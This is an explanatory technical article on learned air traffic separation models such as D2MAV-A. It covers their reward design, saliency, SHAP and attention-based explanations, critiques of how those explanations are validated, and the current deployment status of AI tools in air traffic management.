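# Learned air traffic separation models: analysing their behaviour offline and during live operation

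## What learned separation models do and how they can be studied after training

Learned air traffic separation models are programs that learn, from simulated or recorded flights, to do part of an air traffic controller's job. Some detect when aircraft will come too close, and others choose the changes of speed, heading or level that keep them apart. Engineers have tried to automate this work for more than fifty years, at first with hand-written rules and more recently with machine learning. Some learned models can now guide dozens of aircraft through a crowded simulated sector (a block of airspace under one control position) with almost no errors.

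Post-hoc analysis is the study of a model after its training has finished. Researchers use it to investigate questions that a high simulator score leaves open, such as why the model slowed one aircraft and left its neighbour alone, what traffic would make it fail, and whether working controllers would tolerate its usual behaviour.

### Conflicts, losses of separation and near mid-air collisions

Separation assurance means keeping every pair of aircraft at least a required distance apart. In en route airspace, which aircraft cross between their departure and arrival areas, the usual minima are 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) laterally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures for the basic course at NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider. Meeting either minimum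 is enough, so two aircraft may cross the same point on the map at the same moment if they are at least 1,000 feet apart vertically.

Suppose two airliners are cruising at the same level on crossing routes, and their present speeds will bring them within 2 nautical miles of each other in six minutes. This is a conflict, which is a predicted breach of the required distance if nobody intervenes. If a controller slows one of them in time, the conflict is resolved and no breach happens. If nobody acts, they pass 2 nautical miles apart. This actual breach is a loss of separation, even though the aircraft never came close to touching. A near mid-air collision is a much closer approach. Each study sets its own distance for it, so a count of near mid-air collisions is hard to interpret without that distance.

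Separation assurance also acts earlier than collision avoidance. *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) describes a NASA scheme for small drones in which tactical separation assurance begins three minutes before a near mid-air collision would occur. A "detect and avoid" layer handles conflicts that remain at one minute or less, and an onboard collision avoidance system is the last protection. Airliners already carry such a last-resort system, TCAS, which applies fixed rules and tells pilots to climb or descend.

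Controllers learn to do more than keep aircraft at the minimum separation. Carvell and colleagues describe a fail-safe method in which each instruction should leave aircraft safely apart even if no further instruction follows. For example, a controller can ensure separation by clearing a climbing aircraft to stop 1,000 feet below crossing traffic. A controller who instead lets it climb through, expecting the gap to be wide enough, may also record no losses of separation and still fail on safety. Most learned models are tested only on whether they keep the minimum.

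### Detecting a conflict and resolving one

A detection model takes in the positions, speeds and perhaps the planned routes of aircraft, and outputs a warning, or a probability, that some pair will breach the separation minimum. It can miss a real conflict or raise a false alarm. A resolution model outputs a manoeuvre, which can't be checked against a single correct answer because several manoeuvres may work equally well. A manoeuvre that resolves the conflict between one pair may also push one of them towards a third aircraft.

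The NASA framework separates conflict detection from conflict resolution. Its simulator, Fe3, detects the conflict between two drones and passes the situation to the learned program, which picks a heading change. Fe3 then simulates the next time step, and the exchange repeats until the conflict is gone. Because the learned program doesn't detect conflicts, analysing it can't reveal a missed one. Other resolution models, such as the D2MAV family, have no separate detector. They issue an instruction to every aircraft at every step, even if it is only to carry on, and any conflict detection happens inside the network.

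### The D2MAV models

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and reward. It observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and observes the result. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the agent's policy, the function that maps a situation to an action or to a probability for each action, to increase the total reward. The designers use the reward to specify what they want, but they don't specify how the agent should achieve it.

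Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, applied a learned separation model to an en route sector. Each aircraft was an agent, and all agents shared one neural network. They trained and tested the model in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from TU Delft that models the speed limits of particular aircraft types. Aircraft entered at random intervals, followed fixed routes that crossed or merged, and could change only their speed.

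The first design gave each aircraft information about a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, three in the 2019 experiments. Researchers later called this type of model D2MAV-NC. Somebody has to choose the number for each airspace, and the limit can exclude an aircraft that is further away but will reach the crossing at the same time. Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) removed the limit with D2MAV-A, described in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*. The "A" stands for attention, a mechanism that weighs any number of neighbours and combines the information about them into one summary of constant size.

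The aircraft whose decision is under study is the ownship, and every other aircraft that the model takes into account is an intruder. D2MAV-A receives:

- for the ownship, its distance to the end of its route, speed, acceleration, route identifier and the required separation distance;
- for each intruder, its distance to the end of its route, speed, acceleration and route identifier, along with its distance from the ownship and the distance of each of the two from the point where their routes cross.

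An aircraft counts as an intruder only if it flies the same route as the ownship, or a crossing route on which it has not yet reached the intersection. The model has no information about the rest of the traffic.

Every 12 seconds, the policy chooses whether each aircraft decelerates, holds its current speed or accelerates. Guo, Zhou and Wei, who later built explanation tools for both models, link this interval to en route radar, which updates positions every 12 seconds (*Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning*, 2022).

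The reward at each step is the sum of two parts. With *d* as the distance in nautical miles to the closest intruder, the first part is

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } d < 3 \\ -\alpha + \delta d & \text{if } 3 \le d < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the second is 0 for holding speed and −ψ for any change of speed. Brittain and Wei's 2019 values were α = 0.1 and δ = 0.005. (Their paper wrote β for δ, and its reward had no speed-change term.) An aircraft with a neighbour 9 miles away therefore loses 0.055 per step, one with a neighbour 4 miles away loses 0.08, and anything under 3 miles costs a full point. The 2020 paper sets ψ at 0.001, so one step of lost separation costs as much as a thousand speed changes. It also prints δ as 0.05, which would turn the middle line into a bonus for flying 3 to 10 miles from another aircraft. The accompanying text describes a penalty,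 so this is probably a misprint, but anyone rebuilding the model from the paper would have to catch it.

The papers use the word "conflict" for a distance under 3 miles. In the terms above, this is a loss of separation, but with a smaller minimum than the 5 miles used in the NATS course. The formula shows, without any analysis of the trained network, that the penalty per step is the same at every distance under 3 miles, so a separation of 2.9 miles incurs the same penalty as a near mid-air collision. The formula also leaves out height and the fail-safe standard that controllers learn.

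Brittain and colleagues trained D2MAV-A for 100,000 simulated runs, froze the network, and tested it on 200 new runs in each of three sectors, with 30 aircraft per run. In two sectors, every aircraft left without a loss of separation. In the third, the average was 29.99 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 0.141, which is consistent with one pair coming too close in a single run. Actions picked at random got between 10 and 18 aircraft through on average. The 2019 paper reported the same 29.99 as resolving 99.97% of conflicts, but that percentage is the share of aircraft that left without a loss of separation, including those that would have done so anyway.

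Later studies applied the design to air taxis. *AAM-Gym* (2022) applied D2MAV-A to air taxi corridors. In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023), Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden added vertical manoeuvres and changed the training algorithm. All of these results come from simulation.

### Why nobody can simply read the network

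The inputs, the actions and the reward of D2MAV-A fit on a page. What lies between them does not. The network first turns the ownship's data into a list of 128 numbers, *s*, and does the same for each intruder, giving *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. It then computes a score for each intruder and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$\text{score}_i = s^{\top} W h_i, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\exp(\text{score}_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{score}_j)}$$

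Here *W* is a table of numbers learned in training. The model transforms the weighted sum of the intruders' lists once more, joins it to the ownship's list, and passes the result through two layers of 256 nodes. It outputs a probability for each of the three actions and an estimate of future reward.

Those two layers alone contain about 131,000 adjustable weights. Each weight multiplies a mix of inputs produced by earlier layers, and its effect changes with the traffic. None corresponds to a rule such as "slow down if the aircraft ahead is within 6 miles". An engineer can print every weight and repeat the calculation exactly, yet still be unable to explain the action in terms an air traffic controller would recognise.

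The attention weights η show how much each intruder contributed to the summary, but not whether that intruder pushed the decision towards accelerating or decelerating, or which of its seven inputs mattered. The reward is no better a guide to the network's behaviour, because it records what the designers wanted, and the network may have learned something else that scored equally well in training. The aircraft also affect one another, so a decision to hold speed can make sense only because the aircraft ahead, running the same network, is about to accelerate.

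### "Post-hoc" and "online"

The term "post-hoc" has two meanings in this field, and mixing them up causes confusion. In machine learning, it means after training, when the analyst takes the finished model as it is. In accident investigation, it usually means after an event, such as a loss of separation. An explanation that appears on a controller's screen two seconds after the model gives its advice is post-hoc in the machine learning sense, even though no incident has occurred. Here the term always has the machine learning meaning.

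"Online" analysis takes place while the model is running, fast enough to inform the current decision. Offline analysis uses stored decisions, recorded traffic or simulations, and has no time limit. Online analysis is different from "online learning", in which a model keeps changing its weights as new data arrive. The tested D2MAV models have fixed weights, so they can operate and be explained online without learning from new traffic. This is convenient for a safety case because the test results and explanations still apply to the model in use, whereas further learning would gradually change the model that passed the tests.

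Guo and colleagues built their explanation framework around this division. Pilots and controllers get an online explanation that shows only the few most influential facts. The model makes a new decision every 12 seconds and there are many aircraft in the sector, so a controller has a few seconds at most to read a reason and accept or override the advice. Certification agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) get an offline explanation that covers all the relevant aircraft and all three possible actions. These agencies also need to know whether the model follows stable patterns, since explaining one decision well does not show how the model will make later ones. An incident investigator similarly has hours or weeks to reconstruct one decision and must account for everything that fed into it.

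The split between offline and live analysis is sensible, but Guo and colleagues support it only with argument. They evaluated their tools in the BlueSky simulator, without controllers or certifiers using them. The quick explanation comes from a simpler model that imitates the original and sometimes disagrees with it, so the person with the least time gets less direct evidence of how the original behaves.

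### Where deployment stands

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no air traffic control system in operation automates the controller's decisions. The tools now in use predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but leave the choice of action to the controller. They considered ARGOS, a prototype that EUROCONTROL is developing for its control centre in Maastricht, the closest thing to an exception. ARGOS was not yet in operation, and it relies on hand-designed rules of thumb, so deploying it would not put a learned separation model into service.

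The most prominent launch since then is the FAA's SMART platform, which began limited use around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026. SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict congestion and propose better routes and schedules. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, it plans hours, days or weeks ahead, is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, and is not claimed to improve safety. The FAA extended it to all 22 en route centres on November 10. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists pass its recommendations to a national command centre and then to local managers, who decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for separation.

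SMART was still in validation on December 1, when FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that it runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that the national expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, and that Bedford named no benchmark when a member asked what had shown the tool to be ready. Representative Rick Larsen called the FAA's assurances insufficient and said that aviation unions were contradicting them. SMART is a planning tool, and the same questions would be harder to answer for a model that issued speed or heading changes.

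The German Aerospace Center's research system DIRC, a "digital controller", carries out selected tasks itself and agrees with a human controller on who does what. Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that, in simulation only, teams of DIRC and a human controller handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's defined maximum. Learned separation models therefore have no operational safety record, and the case for or against them has to come from the kinds of evidence below.

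| Kind of evidence | Question | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of stored decisions | Which aircraft and which inputs pushed the model towards this action? | Offline |
| Surrogate models, simpler copies with readable choices | What is the likely reason for the advice on the screen now? | Online |
| Statistics over many simulated flights | How often does separation fail, and what does success cost in delay and speed changes? | Offline |
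| Failure search and formal proof | Which situations defeat the model, and where is failure impossible? | Offline |
| Runtime monitors, checks that run beside the model | Is this particular decision doubtful enough to flag or replace? | Online |
| Controllers' judgement | Does the model handle traffic in a way professionals accept, and do its explanations help them? | Either |
| Replay of recorded traffic | Does the model cope with traffic that no simulator invented? | Offline |
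| Shadow operation, on live traffic with nobody acting on the advice | Does the advice hold up under real conditions and in real time? | Online |

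## Explaining stored decisions: which aircraft and which inputs mattered

An analyst who has stored a traffic situation, along with the action the policy chose in it, can run the policy again on slightly altered copies. If accelerating becomes more likely whenever the aircraft behind moves closer, that aircraft was pushing the decision towards acceleration. A saliency score puts a number on the push: how strongly, and in which direction, one input moved the decision. Guo and colleagues made these scores the offline half of SESAME, their explanation framework for the D2MAV models. (The next section covers the online half.)

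### The Linearly Estimated Gradient

SESAME computes its scores with the Linearly Estimated Gradient (LEG), which Luo, Barut and Jin introduced in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation* (2021) to explain image classifiers. An analyst can use LEG without access to the network's weights, by feeding in inputs and reading the output probabilities.

Call the stored situation $s_0$. It is a list of numbers, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*. The analyst draws a random change *Z*, adds it to the stored situation, runs the policy, and records how much the probability of the action moved:

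$$\hat y = \pi(a \mid s_0 + Z) - \pi(a \mid s_0)$$

After many draws, the analyst fits the straight line that best predicts the movement from the change. With several inputs the line becomes a flat surface, and *g* holds its slope along each input:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat y - g^{\top} Z\right)^2\right]$$

The slopes with the smallest squared error are the saliency scores for that action. To find them, set the derivative with respect to *g* to zero, which gives $\mathbb{E}[Z\hat y] = \mathbb{E}[ZZ^{\top}]\,g$. If the random changes average out to zero, $\mathbb{E}[ZZ^{\top}]$ is their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how widely each input varies and how far the inputs vary together. Provided Σ has an inverse, the solution and its estimate from *n* samples are

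$$\gamma = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[Z\hat y], \qquad \hat\gamma = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i Z_i$$

In an example with one input, the position of the aircraft behind, the policy gives acceleration a probability of 0.50 in the real situation. Moving that aircraft forward by one unit raises the probability to 0.62, a change of +0.12, and moving it back by one unit lowers it to 0.42, a change of −0.08. Multiplying each change in probability by the matching change in position (+1 or −1) gives 0.12 and 0.08, which average 0.10. Dividing this average by the variance of the position changes, which is 1, gives a score of 0.10 per unit.

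The fitted line predicts 0.60 and 0.40, which is 0.02 too low on both sides. The error comes from curvature, which a straight line can't represent. If the probability had been 0.70 on both sides, the score would have been zero, even though the input matters.

Because the probabilities of accelerating, holding and decelerating add up to one, an input's scores for the three actions add up to zero before any rescaling. If an aircraft's approach makes acceleration more likely, it must make at least one of the other two actions less likely.

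The result depends on how far the analyst moves the inputs. Luo and colleagues show that with tiny changes LEG becomes the ordinary gradient, which can be very noisy. With large changes, the fitted line describes situations that have little to do with the original. They chose the spread for images by trying several sizes. Guo and colleagues don't give the spreads they used for aircraft, so a reader can't tell whether a score describes an aircraft 200 metres or 5 miles closer.

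Sampling noise is a smaller worry here than for images. The error of the plain estimate shrinks slowly as samples are added, roughly in proportion to the square root of the ratio of inputs to samples. Luo and colleagues therefore added a penalty that smooths the scores of neighbouring pixels, and still ran the classifier 6,000 times per image in their comparisons. SESAME uses the plain estimate with 1,000 samples per decision. An ownship with six intruders has only 14 inputs to score, so 1,000 samples may well be enough, but the study reports no repeat runs or margins of error to confirm this.

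### Moving aircraft without creating impossible traffic

The inputs describing a traffic situation cannot all be changed independently, as the pixels of a photograph can. Changing an aircraft's distance to a crossing without changing its position, for example, produces a situation that could never occur. Guo and colleagues therefore change only each aircraft's position along its route and its speed. They represent position by longitude, work out the latitude from the route, and derive the distances from the new position. They leave out the route identifier, which never changes, and the acceleration, which only records the previous decision.

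Three rules limit the changes:

- Every aircraft stays on its route.
- The ownship does not pass an intersection.
- No intruder on a conflicting route passes an intersection.

The rules about intersections keep the number of inputs constant. If a crossing aircraft were moved past the intersection, it would drop off D2MAV's list of intruders, and LEG can't fit a linear model to situations with different numbers of inputs.

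Under these rules, an aircraft half a mile short of a crossing can move forward by less than half a mile. The formula needs changes that average zero, so the range of backward movement must shrink too. The scores are therefore based on the smallest movements where the timing is tightest, and no score can measure the effect of an aircraft clearing the crossing.

The analyst sees a saliency map beside a position map. The saliency map has one panel for each of the three actions. Each panel has a row for each aircraft, with coloured squares for its position and speed. Red squares show inputs that pushed the policy towards the action, blue squares show inputs that pushed it away, and deeper colours mean a stronger push. The position map shows the routes and every aircraft in the sector, including those the policy ignored, along with the advice each one received.

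### Aircraft 18, between 14 and 22

The main worked example comes from a simulated sector with 27 aircraft. D2MAV-A advised aircraft 18 to hold its speed. Aircraft 14 was ahead of it on the same route and aircraft 22 was behind.

Aircraft 18 itself and aircraft 22 had the two largest position scores. Moving aircraft 18 back towards 22 made acceleration more likely, and so did moving 22 forward towards 18. Guo and colleagues concluded that the safe distance between the two was a major cause of the advice to hold.

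They treat the two scores as consistent observations, but both may reflect the same fact. If the policy responds to the gap between the aircraft, moving the front one back has the same effect as moving the rear one forward. The scores are good evidence that the gap mattered, but not that it was safe. A policy that tolerated a dangerously small gap, and accelerated only when the gap became even smaller, would produce the same colours.

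Aircraft 14 was the closest intruder, yet its scores were small. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because aircraft 18 was slower than all its intruders, so traffic behind it should get more weight than traffic ahead. They add that 14 had received advice to accelerate, which would widen the gap, and that this may be a sign of learned cooperation. Both ideas are plausible, but the inputs for 18 did not include the advice 14 received at that step, only the acceleration left over from the previous step.

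The study attributes aircraft 14's small scores to relative speed but does not test this explanation. An analyst could easily do so by raising the speed of aircraft 18 in the stored situation until it was catching up with 14, then recomputing the scores. If 14's scores stayed small, the explanation would be wrong.

### Two patterns from a handful of aircraft

Guo and colleagues then looked for regularities that would make the policy more predictable to a certifier. One regularity is that, among three neighbouring aircraft on the same route, the aircraft behind pushes the decision for the middle one towards acceleration, and the aircraft ahead pushes it towards deceleration. The aircraft behind also has more influence on accelerating than on decelerating, while the reverse is true of the aircraft ahead. The evidence comes from two triples, aircraft 18 between 14 and 22, and aircraft 13 between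 9 and 16.

In the other pattern, two aircraft on different routes are about to pass the same intersection. The nearer one accelerates and goes first, while the other holds its speed or slows down. Three of the four pairs fit this pattern (22 and 21, 3 and 17, 4 and 12). In the fourth, aircraft 15 was nearer than aircraft 14, but both accelerated.

The saliency map for aircraft 14 gives high scores to aircraft 18 and 19 as well as to 15. Guo and colleagues infer that 14 accelerated to stay ahead of 18 and 19 because its surroundings were more complex. This could be right, but the rule doesn't specify in advance how complex the surroundings must be before it stops applying, so an analyst could excuse any exception in the same way. The scores also played no part in finding the pattern, because the advised actions can be read directly from the position map.

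All these examples appear to come from one moment in one simulated run. Even if the four pairs were a random sample of such encounters, three out of four would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A simulator can produce thousands of pairs approaching an intersection, so a proper count would take little effort. In the exception, aircraft 14 and 15 both speed up towards the same point. A certifier would most want to know how that case ended, but the study doesn't report how close the two aircraft came.

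### Shapley-value scores

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between the output for this situation and the average output over a set of background situations, and divides it among the inputs. This differs from LEG, which measures the effect of changing an input slightly. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds.

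*SafeRL-Lite* (2025), which describes a software library for reinforcement learning, gives the formula for one action's expected reward. The same formula works for a probability. With *d* inputs, the score of input *j* is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the full set of inputs, and *f*(*S*) is the average output when the inputs in *S* have their real values and the rest vary as they do in the background data. The fraction gives equal weight to every order of revealing the inputs.

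Suppose that the average probability of accelerating is 0.30. Fixing only the position of the aircraft behind at its real value raises it to 0.50, fixing only the ownship's speed raises it to 0.40, and fixing both raises it to 0.80. The position adds 0.20 if it is fixed first and 0.40 if it is fixed second, so its score is the average, 0.30. The speed adds 0.10 if fixed first and 0.30 if fixed second, so its score is 0.20. The two scores add up to the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

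LEG scores are slopes, in probability per unit, and have no such total. SHAP and LEG can give different scores for the same decision without either being wrong. If an aircraft is so close behind that the policy accelerates with near certainty, moving it by 100 metres barely changes the probability of accelerating, so its LEG score is close to zero. Its SHAP score is large because that probability would be far lower in average traffic. SHAP is therefore more useful for explaining why the policy accelerated, and LEG for finding what small change would have altered the advice.

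The exact SHAP calculation needs every combination of inputs. D2MAV-A with six intruders has 47 inputs, which gives about 140 trillion combinations, so analysts use approximations such as Kernel-SHAP. *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model* (Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues) describes the method step by step. Kernel-SHAP picks random combinations of inputs to keep and replaces the other inputs with values from the background data. It then runs the model on each result and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, with the most weight on combinations that keep very few inputs or nearly all of them.

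Filling in values this way can make an aircraft's inputs contradict each other. For example, an intruder's position may come from the stored situation while its distance to the ownship comes from another flight. SESAME avoids this by calculating the distances from the moved positions.

Ebensperger and colleagues applied SHAP to a reinforcement learning model that recommends which runways to use at Charlotte, Denver and Dallas/Fort Worth. Wind, cloud ceiling and visibility came out as the most important inputs, as the team expected, along with the hour of the day at Denver. The model doesn't separate aircraft, but the study shows how much presentation can matter. The team grouped hourly inputs into six-hour blocks and averaged their scores. Shapley scores have to be summed to give a group's total contribution to the output, so averaging six of them makes a block look one-sixth as important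 as it was.

Summing the scores of all the inputs that describe one intruder would give a single score for that aircraft. *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) used SHAP to map which aircraft most influenced a conflict-resolution agent in a BlueSky-based simulator, and tested the maps with users.

### A route-choice agent and a no-fly zone

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applied a simpler kind of saliency to a simpler problem. One aircraft, with no other traffic, crosses a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles from top to bottom, with a circular no-fly zone of radius 5 miles in the middle. At each step the agent turns 5 degrees left, turns 5 degrees right or keeps its heading.

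The network's six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. For each action, the network outputs a Q-value, which is an estimate of the total future reward after taking that action. The saliency score of an input is the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to that input.

In one sample flight of 315 steps, the aircraft curved around the zone and reached the target. The scores for the zone's coordinates peaked around steps 150 to 200, as the aircraft passed the edge, and the target mattered most from step 200 onwards. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent shifting its priority from safety to reaching its goal.

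The design of the experiment undermines that reading. The zone never moved, so the two inputs for its centre were constant, and a network can't learn how to respond to changes in a number that is always 20. It can learn to avoid the zone from the aircraft's own coordinates alone, in which case the gradient for the zone's centre depends partly on the network's initial weights. Moving the zone five miles to the left and checking whether the route moved with it would have shown whether the network used the inputs for the zone's centre.

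The gradient of the highest Q-value can also mislead, because an input that raises all three Q-values by the same amount gets a high score but has no effect on which way the aircraft turns. The gradient of the difference between the two highest Q-values would be a better measure. The distance to the target follows from the aircraft's coordinates, so a separate score for it describes changing the distance without changing the coordinates, which is impossible. The study shows that one can draw such a chart for an air traffic agent, but not that the chart explains how the agent chose.

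### Attention weights as explanations

Some models compute attention weights, which seem to explain their outputs. D2MAV-A computes one for each intruder, and so do several recent models that predict flight paths. Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, trained one of these prediction models, which doesn't issue instructions, on four months of recorded traffic around Incheon airport in South Korea.

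The example covers five minutes on the evening of 14 March 2023. For an arriving aircraft, AC3, the model at first assigned most of the attention weight to AC2, which was ahead on the same arrival route, and very little to AC8, which was approaching from the west. AC8's weight rose sharply when it turned to join the flow ahead of AC3. When AC4 left the flow, it received the lowest weight.

Chai and colleagues attribute AC8's turn to a controller's shortcut instruction, and suggest that the weights give insight into what controllers attend to. But the rise came after AC8 had changed heading, so the weights may reflect only the visible turn, not the controller's reasons. Chai and colleagues call the interpretability of the scores an open question and propose experiments with controllers to settle it.

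*Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025) contains two similar cases, in which the first layer of the network gives most weight to the target aircraft's own data and later layers give more to its neighbours. *Multi-Agent Inverted Transformer for Flight Trajectory Prediction* (2025) measures interpretability by entropy, which is low when attention falls on few aircraft and high when it spreads over many. Its model had lower entropy than an older one, especially in dense traffic. Concentrated weights are easier to read, but they can fall on an aircraft that has no effect on the model's output.

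Language model researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarises the case against. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could lead to identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily weighted words often changed little, while removing lightly weighted ones sometimes severely degraded the result. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such findings don't fully rule out using the weights as explanations. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as still contested and notes that the early studies mostly covered text classifiers.

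Even an attention weight that reflects an input's influence doesn't show the direction of that influence, as a LEG score does. This is a good reason for SESAME to use LEG on D2MAV-A, even though the model already had attention weights. Attention still appeals to developers. A teaching case on the UK's Project Bluebird, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, lists the explanation methods for its learned agent as under investigation, with input perturbation as a candidate and attention as an option for future work.

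### Testing whether the scores are right

Each interpretation above started with a map and offered an explanation that fitted it. To see how often researchers go further, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that 11 papers had based on saliency maps. The researchers who made them had gathered additional evidence for only three.

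Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests by changing the state of two Atari games. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the map lights up around a tunnel through the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when they shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right, so the brightness depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

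Another test, using the game Amidar, is closer to air traffic because the player has to avoid enemies. Observers watching the saliency maps had the impression that nearby enemies were brighter, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent link between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them.

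In SESAME's defence, it moves whole aircraft along real routes, so its altered situations are much closer to ones that could happen than those behind the Atari maps. Those maps come from blurring, masking or otherwise altering pixels, which can produce pictures that the game could never show. SESAME's changes to speed are less realistic. A faster aircraft would normally have accelerated and be further along its route, but LEG varies speed and position independently and leaves the acceleration input unchanged. A score for speed therefore describes an aircraft that is suddenly faster in the same place.

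Fitting a line also hides the effects of combined inputs. Suppose the policy decelerates only if the aircraft ahead is close and the one behind is far away. Moving either aircraft alone may do little, and both can get low scores even though the pair determined the action. SHAP includes such joint effects but splits them between the inputs, so the reader still can't see that the action depended on the combination.

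*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of whether a saliency map depends on the trained network. The analyst replaces the learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Some methods behaved like edge detectors, tracing the outlines of objects in the picture. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) ran the test on reinforcement learning agents, using 1,000 states from each game.

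LEG passed the randomisation test on an image classifier. Luo and colleagues randomised the network layer by layer for 30 images, and the maps faded to nothing or to noise. Guo and colleagues report no such test for the D2MAV models, but it would be useful there because one of the inputs is the distance between the ownship and each intruder. Moving aircraft 18 back and moving aircraft 22 forward both reduce that distance, so even a network with random weights could give the two positions opposite scores. Running LEG on an untrained copy would show how much of the pattern comes from training and how much from the design of the inputs.

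Another common check, described in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to delete the inputs that the explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. Deleting the inputs it marks as unimportant should make little difference. With D2MAV-A, an analyst could remove aircraft 22 from the stored situation, then aircraft 14, and compare the effect on the advice.

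The result of a removal test can depend on how one removes the inputs. Luo and colleagues measured how much of an image they had to mask, starting with the highest-scoring parts, before the classifier changed its answer. When they masked by shifting the brightness, LEG needed 16% of the image and Kernel-SHAP 25%, which favours LEG. When they filled the masked parts with the average colour, LEG needed 12% and Kernel-SHAP 7%, which favours Kernel-SHAP. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats this as a general problem, in which accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A certifier who accepts a removal test should therefore specify its details before anyone computes the scores.

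The direction of an input's effect needs to be tested separately from its size, because a separation policy that speeds up when it should slow down is dangerous even if an analyst has identified the right intruder. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. For a linear classifier, the scores correlated modestly with the size of the effect (0.26) but not with its direction (−0.05, indistinguishable from zero). SHAP may do better on a separation policy with only a few dozen inputs and three actions. LEG is simple to check because each score predicts how much the probability of accelerating should rise or fall if aircraft 22 moves forward half a mile. An analyst can move the aircraft, run the policy once and compare the result with the prediction.

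## Explaining decisions as they are made: simple trees that copy the model

SESAME's quick explanations for controllers come from a surrogate model, a simpler copy of D2MAV-A or D2MAV-NC whose decisions a person can follow step by step. The surrogate is a soft decision tree. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced this type of tree for classifying images.

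### From weighted sums to an action

An ordinary or "hard" decision tree asks one yes-or-no question at each branch, such as whether the closest intruder is within 6 miles. The answers lead to a leaf, which names an action. A soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs at each branch and turns the sum into a probability. In the version that Guo and colleagues use, the probability of going left at branch *k* in situation *s* is

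$$p_k(s) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(s \cdot w_k)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the branch's list of weights, one for each input. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a large positive sum makes going left almost certain, a large negative sum does the same for going right, and a sum of zero gives even odds. A larger β moves the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 unless the sum is zero.

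Multiplying the probabilities along the route from the top of the tree to a leaf gives that leaf's path probability. Each leaf ℓ holds a probability for each action *c*:

$$Q^{\ell}_c = \frac{\exp(\phi^{\ell}_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\phi^{\ell}_{c'})}$$

Training sets the numbers φ, and they then stay the same in all traffic. The traffic affects only which leaf the tree reaches.

Suppose a tree has two levels of branches and β = 1. The gap to the closest intruder is one standard deviation below average (−1), and the ownship's speed is half a standard deviation above average (+0.5). If the top branch has a weight of 2 for the gap and −1 for the speed, the sum is −2.5, so the probability of going right is 0.92. If the next branch has weights of −1.5 and 0.5, the sum is 1.75, and the probability of going left is 0.85. The leaf at the end of this route has a path probability of 0.92 × 0.85, or about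 0.79. If that leaf gives deceleration a probability of 80%, the tree's output is to decelerate.

Frosst and Hinton's trees were slightly more accurate when they averaged all the leaves, weighted by path probability, but then every branch contributed to the answer. Frosst and Hinton used only the most probable leaf so that the explanation is a single path.

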